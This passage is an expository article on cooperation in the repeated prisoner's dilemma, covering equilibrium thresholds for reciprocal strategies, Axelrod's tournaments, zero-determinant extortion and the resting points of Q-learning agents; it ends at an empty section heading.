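# Cooperation among learning agents in the prisoner's dilemma: repeated play, random assignment and rules chosen behind a veil of ignorance

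## The game, its repetition and the agents that learn it

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more when both cooperate than when both defect. Economists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists use it as the standard simple model of conflict between individual and shared interests.

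Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran the first well-known experiment in early 1950, when they had two colleagues play the game a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and makes both the same offer. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, they get early parole, and if both stay silent, they get token sentences. Staying silent is cooperation, and confessing is defection.

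Players in the classical theory know the game and choose their moves by reasoning about it. A learning agent adjusts its behavior in response to the payoffs it has received, often without knowing the rules. Whether such agents come to cooperate depends on how often they meet, how they learn and whom they face.

### A single encounter

Four letters stand for the payoffs. T is what a player gets for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 the game looks like this, the row player's payoff first:

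| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Defecting gives the row player one more point either way, so the row player doesn't need to guess what the column player will do or know the column player's payoffs. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation. The column player is in the same position, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating.

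A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. Mutual defection is one, because a player who switches to cooperation drops from 1 to 0. It is the only one, because in every other outcome a player who cooperates would gain by defecting. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other outcome makes someone better off without making someone else worse off. Mutual defection is the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto efficient. The outcome with 4 for one player and 0 for the other is efficient, so an efficient outcome need not be fair. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes the dilemma as a game whose only Nash equilibrium is not Pareto efficient.

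The payoffs stand for whatever a player pursues, selfish or not, and even a small difference in aims can create the dilemma. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) use the same 4, 3, 1, 0 matrix in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* and give a related game in which two agents each choose a quality level from 0 to 7 for their half of a service. The service is only as good as its worse half. Each agent's payoff is that quality, plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower level, or 2 if they tie. If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 10, the other then has a reason to drop to 5, and the only equilibrium is for both to choose zero.

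### The same game as a donation

Subtracting 1 from every payoff in the table gives 3, 2, 0 and −1, which are the payoffs of a donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c = 1 to give the other player a benefit b = 3, and a defector does nothing, so T = b, R = b − c, P = 0 and S = −c. Subtracting the same amount from every payoff doesn't change how the moves compare, so both games have the same dominant moves and equilibria.

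Not every prisoner's dilemma is a donation game. In a donation game, defecting saves the cost c whatever the other player does, a property that *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) lists as "equal gains from switching". With payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0, a defector gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against another defector, and no choice of b and c reproduces that. Another standard condition, 2R > T + S, rules out games in which two players would do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating. In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, taking turns gives each player an average of 2 a round, against 3 for steady cooperation.

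The donation form also makes it easy to calculate cooperation rates from payoffs. If one player cooperates in a fraction x of rounds and the other in a fraction y, the first averages 1 + 3y − x and the second 1 + 3x − y. The mean of the two is 1 + x + y, so a pair that averages 2.4 points is cooperating 70 per cent of the time. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) relies on the same property to report efficiency as a percentage of cooperation. The first player's average exceeds the second's by 4(y − x), so the player who cooperates less always scores more than the partner, although a cooperator can still do well.

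### Playing it again

When the same two players play the game repeatedly, a strategy is a rule that gives a move for every possible history of play. Defecting in one round can lower a player's payoffs in later rounds, and how much it can lower them depends on what the players know about when the game will end.

Suppose both players know that there will be exactly 100 rounds. Nothing follows round 100, so both defect in it. Play in round 99 then cannot affect round 100, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. It relies on the strong assumption that each player will remain certain that the other reasons this way, even after a long run of cooperation that such reasoning rules out. Flood and Dresher's subjects did not play like that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people behave in long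 games of known length much as they do in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds.

Repetition also exposes a weakness in Nash equilibrium, which tests strategies only along the path that play actually takes. Suppose one player always defects, and the other defects unless it has itself already cooperated twice, after which it always cooperates. Both defect forever and neither can gain by changing strategy, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Yet the second player's rule includes a foolish instruction to keep cooperating with a relentless defector, which goes untested because play never reaches the point where it applies. Reinhard Selten's stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, requires the strategies to be best replies to each other from every point that play could reach, including points it never does. The stricter test matters for cooperation because cooperation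 usually rests on a threat, and a threat deters nobody if carrying it out would hurt the player who made it. It matters even more for learning agents, because an agent that tries moves at random will eventually reach situations that Nash equilibrium doesn't test.

Most research removes the known last round by using a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff in the round after that counts δ² times as much, and so on. A steady payoff of 3 per round is then worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

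The discount factor δ can also be read as the probability that the game continues after each round, with payoffs left undiscounted. The chance that play lasts for at least t more rounds is then δ to the power t, so the expected total payoff equals the discounted sum just given. The expected number of rounds is ten at δ = 0.9 and two at δ = 0.5. John Nash had already noted this equivalence in his written comments on Flood's draft report. *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017) calls the continuation probability the discount factor. Other papers assume infinitely many rounds without discounting and compare average payoffs, which is the limit as δ approaches 1.

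With learning agents, the two readings need not match, because an experimenter can set the chance of another round and the discount factor separately. The chance of another round is part of the game, whereas the discount factor is a setting in the agent that determines how much weight it gives later payoffs. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) also use the 4, 3, 1, 0 matrix. They set their agents' discount factor to 1 and divide play into episodes with a fixed number of rounds.

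A rule covering every possible history is too large to study directly, so much of the literature restricts players to memory-one strategies, which depend only on the previous round. That round leaves a player in one of four states, CC, CD, DC or DD (its own move first), with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1 respectively. Its strategy consists of a probability of cooperating after each state, plus a fifth probability for the opening round. If every probability is 0 or 1, there are sixteen possible strategies, not counting differences in the opening move. One player's CD is the other's DC, so if the first cooperates after CD with probability 0.5 and the second cooperates after DC with probability 0.8, both cooperate in the next round with probability 0.4. Calculating every such transition probability gives a table of sixteen numbers, which together with the opening moves determines the expected payoffs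 of the whole repeated game.

The restriction to memory-one strategies is less limiting than it seems. *From extortion to generosity* (2013) cites a result by William Press and Freeman Dyson that a memory-one player's long-run payoff against any opponent equals its payoff against some memory-one opponent. An opponent with a longer memory therefore can't produce new outcomes against such a player. This holds only while the player's four probabilities stay fixed, and a learner keeps changing them.

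### Agents that learn

*A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026), on multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), divides a learning agent into a policy, which maps the situation to a move or to probabilities of moves, and a learning algorithm, which revises the policy from experience. In the repeated dilemma, the situation may be one of the four memory-one states, or it may contain less information. When Leung and colleagues' agents choose a move, they see only the last move they have on record for their partner, so each agent learns four numbers, one for each combination of that recorded move and its own possible move.

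Q-learners keep a table estimating the long-run payoff of each move in each situation, and mostly take the move with the higher estimate. Gradient learners adjust their probabilities of cooperating in small steps, in whatever direction raises their own payoff fastest. Other agents model the other player to predict its next move or how it will learn. Language models, which are networks trained on large amounts of text, can take the rules and the record of play as written input and reply with a move. They start the game with tendencies learned in training, and usually adapt during it only through the record in their input, because their parameters stay fixed.

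Researchers often train such agents in self-play, against copies of the same learner. Maisonhaute and colleagues point out that "self-play" can mean either that the players share a learning algorithm but develop separate policies, or that they share the policy itself.

Reinforcement learning for a single agent normally assumes that the same move in the same situation keeps the same expected result. This assumption fails when another agent is also learning, because that agent's behavior changes as it learns. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) stresses that these changes come from the structured learning of the other agents, not from random noise that averages out over time.

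The 4, 3, 1, 0 game shows how a learner's records can mislead it when the other player changes. Let q be the chance that the other player cooperates. Cooperating then earns 3q on average and defecting earns 3q + 1, so defecting is better by one point whatever q is. But a learner does not see both figures at once. Suppose it last tried cooperating when q was 0.9, and recorded 2.7. It has been defecting since, q has fallen to 0.2, and defecting now earns 1.6. Cooperation looks better in the learner's records, although defecting was the better move throughout. In the repeated game, the best reply can itself change. Defecting is the best reply to a partner that always defects, but cooperating may be the best reply to one that rewards cooperation and punishes defection, and a partner that is still learning can change from one into the other.

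### What it means to sustain cooperation

Whether cooperation can be sustained is three separate questions. One is whether cooperation is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its strategy while the other keeps to its own. Cooperation is not an equilibrium when the game is played once. It can be when the game is repeated, but so can many other patterns of play, including unending defection. A family of results known as the folk theorem implies that, if the players care enough about the future, then for any fraction from 0 to 1 there is a Nash equilibrium in which they cooperate with each other in that fraction of rounds. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider this a problem because a player still has to know which equilibrium to play.

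Whether learners reach a cooperative equilibrium depends on their learning dynamics. Two agents can start from random behaviour and settle into defection even though a cooperative equilibrium exists, and theorems about incentives do not predict this outcome. Leung and colleagues kept the payoffs and the basic learning method the same and changed only what their agents could observe, which determined whether cooperation took hold. Stale estimates like those above can also lead Q-learners to cooperate for a time in a game where defection dominates.

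Cooperation, once established, may not survive mistakes or unfamiliar partners. Players in an equilibrium make exactly the moves they intend, but learning agents make mistakes, and many occasionally defect on purpose to see what happens. Between two players who never forgive, one accidental defection ends cooperation permanently. Agents that learned to cooperate while training together may also fail to cooperate with an agent they did not train with. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a model by Moon and Conitzer in which news of a defection spreads through a social network, so that people the defector never wronged may retaliate too. As the model's parameters changed gradually, the largest group able to sustain cooperation dropped abruptly from all the players to none.

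### What a lottery can decide

Proposals that use chance to support cooperation differ in what they randomize. They may randomize who plays whom. If a population of 30 draws new partners every round, the chance of facing the same partner in the next round is 1 in 29, so a player rarely gets to retaliate against the partner who defected. If partners are drawn only once per repeated game, each pair keeps playing together and ordinary retaliation still works.

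A draw may instead decide who has which role. This matters only when the roles differ, and in the symmetric matrix above the row and column players face the same choice. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides which player can give, and that giving takes 1 from the giver's payoff and adds 3 to the receiver's. Before the toss, each player's expected payoff is (3 − 1)/2 = 1 under a rule that the giver must give, and 0 under a rule that the giver may keep everything. After the toss, the giver would rather keep everything. Philosophers say that players who choose a rule before the toss choose it behind a veil of ignorance.

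Finally, the draw may decide whose rule applies. Each player writes an instruction for both, and both must follow one drawn at random. If instructions can name people, a player does best to write "I defect, you cooperate", which gives its author 4 when drawn, compared with 3 for "we both cooperate". Two players who write the selfish instruction average 2 each, and two who write the cooperative one get 3 each. If only one is selfish, that player averages 3.5 and the other 1.5. These payoffs make the choice of instruction another prisoner's dilemma.

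Combining the lottery over rules with a random draw of roles removes the conflict. If a rule may refer only to roles, and the roles are assigned by lot after the rule is chosen, a player who proposes "row defects, column cooperates" has an expected payoff of 2 under that rule, compared with 3 under "both cooperate". This assumes that the players obey the chosen rule. In a single encounter, each would still gain a point by ignoring an instruction to cooperate, so a lottery over rules needs either an enforcer or future encounters in which disobedience lowers a player's payoff.

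## How reciprocity makes cooperation stable

In a single round, defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. In the repeated game, the other player can respond in later rounds, and cooperation is stable if that response makes the defector lose more than the point gained. How patient the players must be depends on the strategy they use to respond. All the strategies below work only if the same two players meet again. Among strangers, someone other than the victim would have to punish the defector.

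### How patient the players must be

Under grim trigger, both players cooperate until someone defects, and then both defect for good. A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who defects gets 4 now and 1 in every later round, worth 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3. In general the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) gives the same condition in rescaled payoffs, with P set to 0 and T to 1. R then becomes r = 2/3, and the condition is r + δ − 1 ≥ 0.

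The threat is credible because once both players are defecting for good, neither can gain by cooperating alone. Grim trigger is therefore subgame-perfect, not just a Nash equilibrium, when δ is at least 1/3. The punishment hurts the punisher as much as the offender, and both would gain by agreeing to cooperate again. Grim trigger is still subgame-perfect because the definition requires only that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone at any point in the game.

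Win-stay, lose-shift has a much shorter punishment. A player using it cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round, and defects otherwise. Suppose both use it, and one of them defects during a run of cooperation. Their moves now differ, so both defect in the next round. Those moves match, so both then cooperate again. The defector gets 4 and then 1 instead of 3 and 3, gaining 1 now and losing 2 in the next round. Defecting brings no net gain if 2δ ≥ 1, so the threshold is δ = 1/2, or (T − R)/(R − P) in general. This threat is also credible, because a player who cooperated in the punishment round would get 0 instead of 1 and delay the return to cooperation by a round.

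### Why tit-for-tat's threat is not credible

A tit-for-tat player copies the partner's previous move. In the donation form of the game, a player who cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner gives up 1 now and gets 3 in the next round, which is worth 3δ today. If δ is above 1/3, cooperating brings a net gain in every round, so always cooperating is a best reply to tit-for-tat. Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate with each other, so they are in Nash equilibrium when δ is at least 1/3.

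The same calculation gives a player a reason not to carry out the threat. If a player does best by cooperating in every round, that includes the round after the partner has defected, when tit-for-tat requires retaliation. Take δ = 1/2, and suppose the partner has just defected once. A player who retaliates starts an alternation and gets 4, 0, 4, 0 and so on, worth 4/(1 − δ²) = 5.33. A player who cooperates instead gets 3 in every round, worth 6. When δ is below 1/3, tit-for-tat against itself is not an equilibrium, because a player gains by defecting first. At δ = 0.2, steady cooperation is worth 3.75, and defecting in every round against tit-for-tat is worth 4.25. Tit-for-tat against itself is subgame-perfect only when δ is exactly 1/3, where a player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting after every history.

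Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that the problem extends well beyond tit-for-tat. They considered strategies without randomization in which a player responds only to the other's past moves. If a pair of such strategies remains subgame-perfect when the other player's discount factor changes slightly, both players must be defecting in every round. They concluded that cooperative equilibria of this type depend on exact numerical values. The result does not apply to grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift, because these strategies also respond to the player's own moves.

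Tit-for-tat can be less reliable at sustaining cooperation when players learn. A program that always plays tit-for-tat will retaliate even when this lowers its score, so its partner does best to cooperate. A learner that starts with tit-for-tat and adjusts to its payoffs may find that retaliating against another tit-for-tat player loses points, and stop retaliating. Its partner can then exploit it by defecting.

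The thresholds also depend on the payoffs. Many studies, including the best-known computer tournaments, use 5, 3, 1, 0 instead of 4, 3, 1, 0, which makes cooperation harder to sustain:

| Both players use | Smallest δ with 4, 3, 1, 0 | Smallest δ with 5, 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1/2 | none below 1 |
| Tit-for-tat, as a Nash equilibrium | 1/3 | 2/3 |
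| Tit-for-tat, as a subgame-perfect equilibrium | exactly 1/3 only | none |

### The folk theorem and what it leaves open

Threats can support many patterns of play besides full cooperation. *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (2015) states a general result that James Friedman proved in 1971. If some mixture of outcomes gives each player a higher average payoff than an equilibrium of the one-shot game, and the players are patient enough, then some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game yields those same average payoffs. The players follow an agreed pattern and, as in grim trigger, switch permanently to the one-shot equilibrium if anyone departs from it.

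*The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) extended the result to payoffs below the one-shot equilibrium but above the lowest payoff the other players can force on someone. The extension adds nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player can always secure 1 by defecting, and 1 is also the payoff from mutual defection.

Some of the resulting equilibria are very unequal. Suppose one player cooperates in every round while the other alternates between cooperating and defecting, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent defection. The first player averages 1.5 per round and the second 3.5. The first player is most tempted to defect in a round when the other is due to cooperate. Even then, it has no incentive to defect if δ is at least about 0.77, because the permanent defection that follows would give it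 an even lower average.

Always defecting remains an equilibrium at every discount factor, even when players are patient enough to sustain cooperation. If the other player will defect whatever happens, cooperating loses a point and gains nothing later. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) gives always defecting as an example of a subgame-perfect equilibrium in the infinitely repeated game. Equilibrium analysis alone cannot predict which equilibrium a population will reach, as Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*.

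### Why a known last round matters

The folk theorem fails for a prisoner's dilemma of known length. Backward induction already rules out cooperation in any subgame-perfect equilibrium, and *Reputation and Repeated Games* adds that no Nash equilibrium contains cooperation either, so even threats that nobody would carry out cannot sustain it. If a pair of strategies leads to any cooperation, a player who cooperates in the last round where it happens could gain a point by defecting instead. That player would lose nothing later, because both players were going to defect in all the remaining rounds anyway, for 1 point each, and a player who keeps defecting gets at least 1 per round whatever the partner does.

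People still cooperate in such games, and *Optimin achieves super-Nash performance* (2022) reports that cooperation in the early rounds is more common in longer games. The paper also shows that a cooperator stands to lose little. Two players who follow tit-for-tat in a 100-round game each have 297 points after round 99, so even a player whose partner defects in the last round ends up with nearly three times the 100 points each would have earned if both had always defected.

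A little uncertainty about the other player can also restore cooperation among players who reason perfectly. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that if there is a small chance that the players' payoffs differ from those of the ordinary game, a long finite game has equilibria with payoffs close to any in the folk theorem. A player who might be facing someone who prefers to reciprocate has a reason to cooperate until near the end, which gives a player without that preference a reason to act as if it had one.

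### One mistaken defection

So far the players have made only the moves they intended. Now suppose both players start by cooperating, but the first player defects by accident in round 2. The table shows what happens, with the first player's move listed first. The last column gives the long-run share of cooperative moves if each intended move has a 1 per cent chance of being reversed.

| Both players use | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Long-run cooperation |
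|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | CC | DC | CD | DC | CD | 50% |
| Grim trigger | CC | DC | DD | DD | DD | 1% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CC | DC | DD | CC | CC | 97% |

In round 3 under tit-for-tat, the second player copies the first player's accidental defection, while the first player copies the second's cooperation from round 2. They then take turns defecting and average 2 points each. Another mistake can restore cooperation or push both players into unending defection. If ε is the chance of a mistake, a tit-for-tat player cooperates with probability 1 − ε after the other player cooperates and ε after the other player defects. In the long run, two such players cooperate at a rate x that satisfies x = (1 − ε)x + ε(1 − x), so x = 1/2 for any ε above zero. Making mistakes rarer therefore delays the first breakdown but does not raise the long-run rate of cooperation.

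Grim trigger never recovers from a mistake. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers after a single round of mutual defection, but the partner loses more than the player who made the mistake. Across rounds 2 and 3, the player who made the mistake gets 5 points instead of 6, and the partner gets 1.

Win-stay, lose-shift is weak against a partner that always defects. A player using it cooperates every second round and averages 0.5, while the defector averages 2.5. A tit-for-tat player would lose only the first round. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 instead, the defector would average 3, the same as it could get by cooperating. This is why the threshold table has no discount factor below 1 for win-stay, lose-shift with those payoffs.

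### How much forgiveness is affordable

Generous tit-for-tat deals with mistakes by sometimes ignoring a defection. A player using it always cooperates after the partner cooperates, and cooperates with probability q after the partner defects. A higher q ends retaliation sooner after a mistake, but if q is too high, the partner can gain by defecting.

Wolfe and Plotkin give a simple way to find the limit. In the donation form of the game, a player who cooperates once more pays the cost c, and its generous partner becomes more likely to cooperate in the next round. The increase in probability is 1 − q, because the partner would have cooperated with probability q anyway. With a benefit of b, the extra cooperation therefore brings in b(1 − q) on average. Without discounting, cooperating pays as long as b(1 − q) ≥ c, or

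q ≤ 1 − c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, a player can forgive up to two defections in three without making constant defection more profitable than cooperation. At that limit, a partner that always defects receives cooperation in two thirds of rounds and averages 1 + 3 × 2/3 = 3, the same as it would get by cooperating. If the future counts for less, the limit becomes 1 − c/(bδ). This is 0.63 at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 1/3, where generous tit-for-tat forgives nothing and becomes ordinary tit-for-tat.

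Even a little forgiveness greatly increases cooperation. With a 1 per cent chance of a mistake, two players who each forgive one defection in ten cooperate about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent under tit-for-tat. Forgiving two in three raises this to between 98 and 99 per cent, but any more forgiveness would make constant defection the better reply, so this rate leaves no margin for error about the payoffs.

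### Axelrod's tournaments

Robert Axelrod, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, tested reciprocal strategies by having computer programs play each other. He recruited mainly experts in game theory for the first tournament, described in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter, 1983) reports that fourteen people sent in programs and that Axelrod added one that moved at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The program with the highest total won.

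Anatol Rapoport submitted the winning program, tit-for-tat, which was also the shortest in the field. It averaged 504 points a match, compared with the 600 it would have earned from unbroken mutual cooperation. Axelrod called the top eight programs "nice" because they were never the first to defect, except for some that did so at the very end of a match. The lowest-scoring of these eight averaged 472 points, and the highest-scoring of the other programs averaged 401.

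A program called Joss shows how the others lost points. It played like tit-for-tat, except that it answered one in ten acts of cooperation with a defection. Against tit-for-tat, the first of these surprise defections set off the same alternation as an accidental one, and a later one left both programs defecting for the rest of the match. Joss won the match by 230 points to 225, but did badly in the tournament because its surprise defections broke down cooperation in one match after another.

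*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports the second tournament, whose 62 entrants knew the results of the first. They did not know how long the matches would be, and the lengths Axelrod drew averaged 151 rounds. Rapoport submitted tit-for-tat again, and it won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with one of the bottom fifteen.

Tit-for-tat won even though it can never outscore its opponent in a match. It defects only in reply to a defection, so it never defects more often than its opponent. It won by sustaining cooperation with programs willing to cooperate and limiting its losses against the rest. Axelrod credited its success to being nice, quick to retaliate, forgiving and easy for others to understand.

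A later paper, *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* by Amnon (not Anatol) Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), narrowed that conclusion by reanalysing the scores of the first tournament. They divided the fifteen programs into three groups of five in every possible way, and had the three group winners play a final. Tit-for-tat won only 11 per cent of these contests, while a program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30 per cent. When the eight nice programs played only each other, tit-for-tat tied for last place because the programs knew which round was the last. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program beat it by 600 to 595, the result of 198 rounds of cooperation, a surprise defection in round 199 and mutual defection in round 200. Since the nice programs otherwise all cooperated with each other, those few points decided the ranking.

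Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, recovered the original code for the second tournament's programs and ran the contest 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the runs. Otto Borufsen's entry, a version of tit-for-tat that could also escape feuds and check for unresponsive opponents, won 31 per cent. Tit-for-tat's original win was therefore likely but not certain. It also depended on a cooperative field, in which programs cooperated 75 per cent of the time.

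When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1 per cent chance of being reversed, cooperation fell to 65 per cent and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten, but Borufsen's program stayed. They note this test is a little unfair, since many entrants would have planned for mistakes if the rules had included them. When 272 strategies played without mistakes, computers had tuned most of the leaders by trial and error, and Borufsen's program ranked sixteenth, the highest of the original entries. The top strategies cooperated with one another but took advantage of weaker ones.

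### Reciprocity in a changing population

Axelrod extended his tournament by simulating a population in which successful strategies spread. Each program's share of the matches in one round depended on its score in the round before. Harrington, the only program in the tournament's top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weak programs. As those programs disappeared, Harrington lost its source of points, and by the thousandth generation it was extinct. Tit-for-tat was then in the lead and still growing.

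Axelrod also showed that reciprocators can gain a foothold among defectors if they arrive in a cluster. In the running example with δ = 0.9, two tit-for-tat players earn an average of 30 points each over the game, and two defectors earn 10 each. A tit-for-tat player who meets a defector loses the first round and earns 9. If the newcomers play a fraction f of their games with each other, they average 30f + 9(1 − f), which exceeds 10 when f is above 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. A cluster of defectors can't invade an established group of reciprocators in the same way, because a defector earns only 13 against a tit-for-tat player and 10 against another defector, while the reciprocators earn 30 with each other.

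Simulations that allow a wider range of strategies do not support the view, which Hofstadter took from Axelrod, that cooperation is permanent once established. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, whose work Wolfe and Plotkin summarize, simulated strategies that respond with fixed probabilities to the partner's last move. Defection took over in most of the populations. Occasionally tit-for-tat held back the defectors long enough for generous tit-for-tat to replace it, and the generous population then resisted invasion. When Lorens Imhof and Nowak let new strategies keep appearing by mutation, populations cycled endlessly between cooperation and defection. Among reciprocators who rarely make mistakes, unconditional cooperators do almost as well as anyone else and can become common by chance, which gives defectors someone to exploit.

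Win-stay, lose-shift is less vulnerable to this sort of decay. If a player using it defects by accident against an unconditional cooperator, it keeps defecting because the two players' moves differ, and it earns 4 points a round until another mistake occurs. Unconditional cooperators are therefore exploited if they begin to spread. In 1993 Nowak and Sigmund argued that win-stay, lose-shift can outperform tit-for-tat for this reason and because it recovers quickly from mistakes. Some Q-learners also learn this strategy.

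### Extortion

A player can also use reciprocity to take an unequal share. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a memory-one player can force a fixed linear relation between its own long-run payoff and its partner's, whatever the partner does. They called these strategies zero-determinant because, in the proof, a determinant (a number calculated from a table of payoffs and probabilities) equals zero. Generous tit-for-tat is one of them when it forgives two defections in three, its limit, because its partner then averages 3 points however the partner plays.

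An extortionate strategy fixes a relation that favours its user. Suppose a player cooperates with probability 0.6 after the partner cooperates, and never after the partner defects. If the partner cooperates in a fraction y of rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a fraction 0.6y. The donation form then gives the average payoffs:

- extortioner: 1 + 3y − 0.6y = 1 + 2.4y
- partner: 1 + 3(0.6y) − y = 1 + 0.8y

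Both players would get 1 from mutual defection. Whatever the partner does, the extortioner's gain above 1 is three times the partner's. The partner still gets a higher payoff the more often it cooperates, so a partner that learns only from its own payoff has an incentive to cooperate in every round. It then gets 1.8 and the extortioner gets 3.4. A partner willing to lower its own payoff can resist by always defecting, which brings both payoffs down to 1.

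Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze replied in 2013 that extortion would not last in an evolving population, because extortioners do badly against each other. When two players use the strategy above, each cooperates 0.6 times as often as the other. This is possible only if neither ever cooperates, so each gets 1 point per round, while two reciprocators who avoid mistakes each get 3. An extortioner needs partners who give in, and it meets fewer of them as its strategy spreads.

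The same technique can produce generous strategies. Suppose a player always cooperates after its partner cooperates and forgives two defections in seven. In any conflict, it falls short of 3 points by exactly twice as much as its partner does, but two such players get the full 3 from each other. When Knight and colleagues added a set of newer strategies to Axelrod's second tournament, a generous zero-determinant strategy came first and tit-for-tat fourth. The other zero-determinant strategies were scattered through the ranking.

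## How Q-learners arrive at cooperation or defection

Two players who already use grim trigger or win-stay, lose-shift have good reason to keep cooperating, but a learner has to find such a strategy by trial and error while its partner is also learning. Much of the research on how this happens concerns Q-learners, and economists have done a good deal of it because they are interested in pricing. Two sellers who both keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. Economists call this collusion, and Q-learning programs have learned to do it by themselves in simulated markets.

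### The update

A Q-learner with a memory of one round keeps eight numbers, one for each move in each of the four states CC, CD, DC and DD. The number Q(s, a) is its estimate of the total discounted payoff from making move a in state s and choosing well afterwards. After each round, the learner revises only the estimate for the move it has just made. If it made move a in state s, received a payoff r and is now in state s′, the new estimate is

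Q(s, a) + α[r + δ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)].

The term max Q(s′, ·) is the higher of the two estimates in the new state. The sum r + δ max Q(s′, ·) is the value of the round according to the learner's current estimates. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the way the old estimate moves toward that value. Suppose δ = 0.6, α = 0.1, both players have just defected, and the learner's higher estimate in this state is 5, for defecting again. If both defect again, the learner gets 1 and returns to the same state. The value of the round is then 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4, so the estimate drops from 5 to 4.9.

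Most of these learners choose moves by the ε-greedy rule. With probability 1 − ε, the learner makes the move with the higher estimate, and otherwise it picks a move at random. Without the random picks, it would never make a move whose estimate was wrongly low, so it would never correct that estimate.

### Where learning can come to rest

A table of estimates is a resting point if none of its entries changes on average while both players act on it. Usui and Ueda (2021) and Meylahn and Janssen (2022) showed that when two Q-learners with one round of memory use the same strategy, only three strategies can be resting points: always defect, grim trigger and win-stay-lose-shift.

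The learner's best move in any state depends only on the move the partner is about to make, because the two players' moves determine both the payoff and the next state. If the partner is about to make the same move in two states, the learner's best move is the same in both.

This rules out tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat partner cooperates after both CC and CD, since the learner has just cooperated in each case. The learner's best move is therefore the same in both states, but tit-for-tat requires it to cooperate after CC and defect after CD. Both moves could be best only if they were worth exactly the same, which without exploration happens only at δ = 1/3.

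Any other strategy that treats CD and DC differently fails for a similar reason. One player's CD is the other's DC, so two players using such a strategy make opposite moves whenever their last moves differed. To be at rest, each must find it best to defect when the partner is about to cooperate and to cooperate when the partner is about to defect. But after CC both players make the same move, so each must also find it best to match the partner, which contradicts the first requirement.

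The remaining strategies make the same move after CD as after DC. A learner gives up a point when it cooperates with a partner who is about to cooperate, so it will do this only if it leads to a better next round. That requires the partner to cooperate after CC and defect after CD or DC. Grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift both do this, and differ only in what they do after mutual defection. Every other strategy that ever cooperates gives the learner a reason to defect instead, so the only other candidate is always defect.

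The next table gives the estimates at each resting point with δ = 0.6 and no exploration.

| Both players use | Last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | any | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Grim trigger | CC | 7.5 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Grim trigger | any other | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CC or DD | 7.5 | 7.3 | 0.2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CD or DC | 3.3 | 5.5 | 2.2 |

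Win-stay, lose-shift has only a narrow margin here, 7.5 against 7.3, and exploration narrows it further. At δ = 0.6, the strategy stops being a resting point once both players make the lower-rated move in more than about 3.5 per cent of rounds. At δ = 0.9, the limit is about 10 per cent.

### From defection to cooperation in three steps

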